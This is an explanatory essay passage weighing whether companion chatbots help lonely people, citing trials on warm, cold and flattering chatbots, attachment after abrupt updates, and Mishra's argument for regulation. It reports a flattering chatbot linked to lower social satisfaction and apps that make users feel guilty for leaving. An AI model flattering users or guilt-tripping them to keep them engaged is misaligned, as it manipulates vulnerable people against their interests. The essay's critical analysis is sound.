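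A companion chatbot may be a sensible choice for a lonely person, who may have no friendships to neglect, unlike a bird that neglects its own eggs to sit on a plaster one. According to AIBM, some users in early studies reported less loneliness and better moods. De Freitas also thinks that reliable support can do good, and distinguishes secure attachment from a dysfunctional kind that can develop when a companion becomes unpredictable, such as after an abrupt update. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that the company can withdraw the product altogether, and that these relationships have no natural end. A lonely person who relies on a companion therefore also relies on the company behind it.

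The trials give little reason to expect benefits, but they did not focus on lonely people. A month with a warm chatbot improved neither emotional nor social health compared with a month with a cold one. People who discussed their feelings had slightly worse emotional health afterward (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who used the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. A companion chatbot might likewise make awkward early conversations seem less worthwhile to someone trying to make friends, or it might provide some practice for those conversations.

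Mishra objects that treating companionship as a personal choice lets companies avoid responsibility for how they design it. People who never joined a social network still live in a society that social networks have changed, and companion chatbots could change society in the same way. That is a reason to regulate apps that make users feel guilty for leaving, whether or not users respond to them as automatically as birds respond to sign stimuli.
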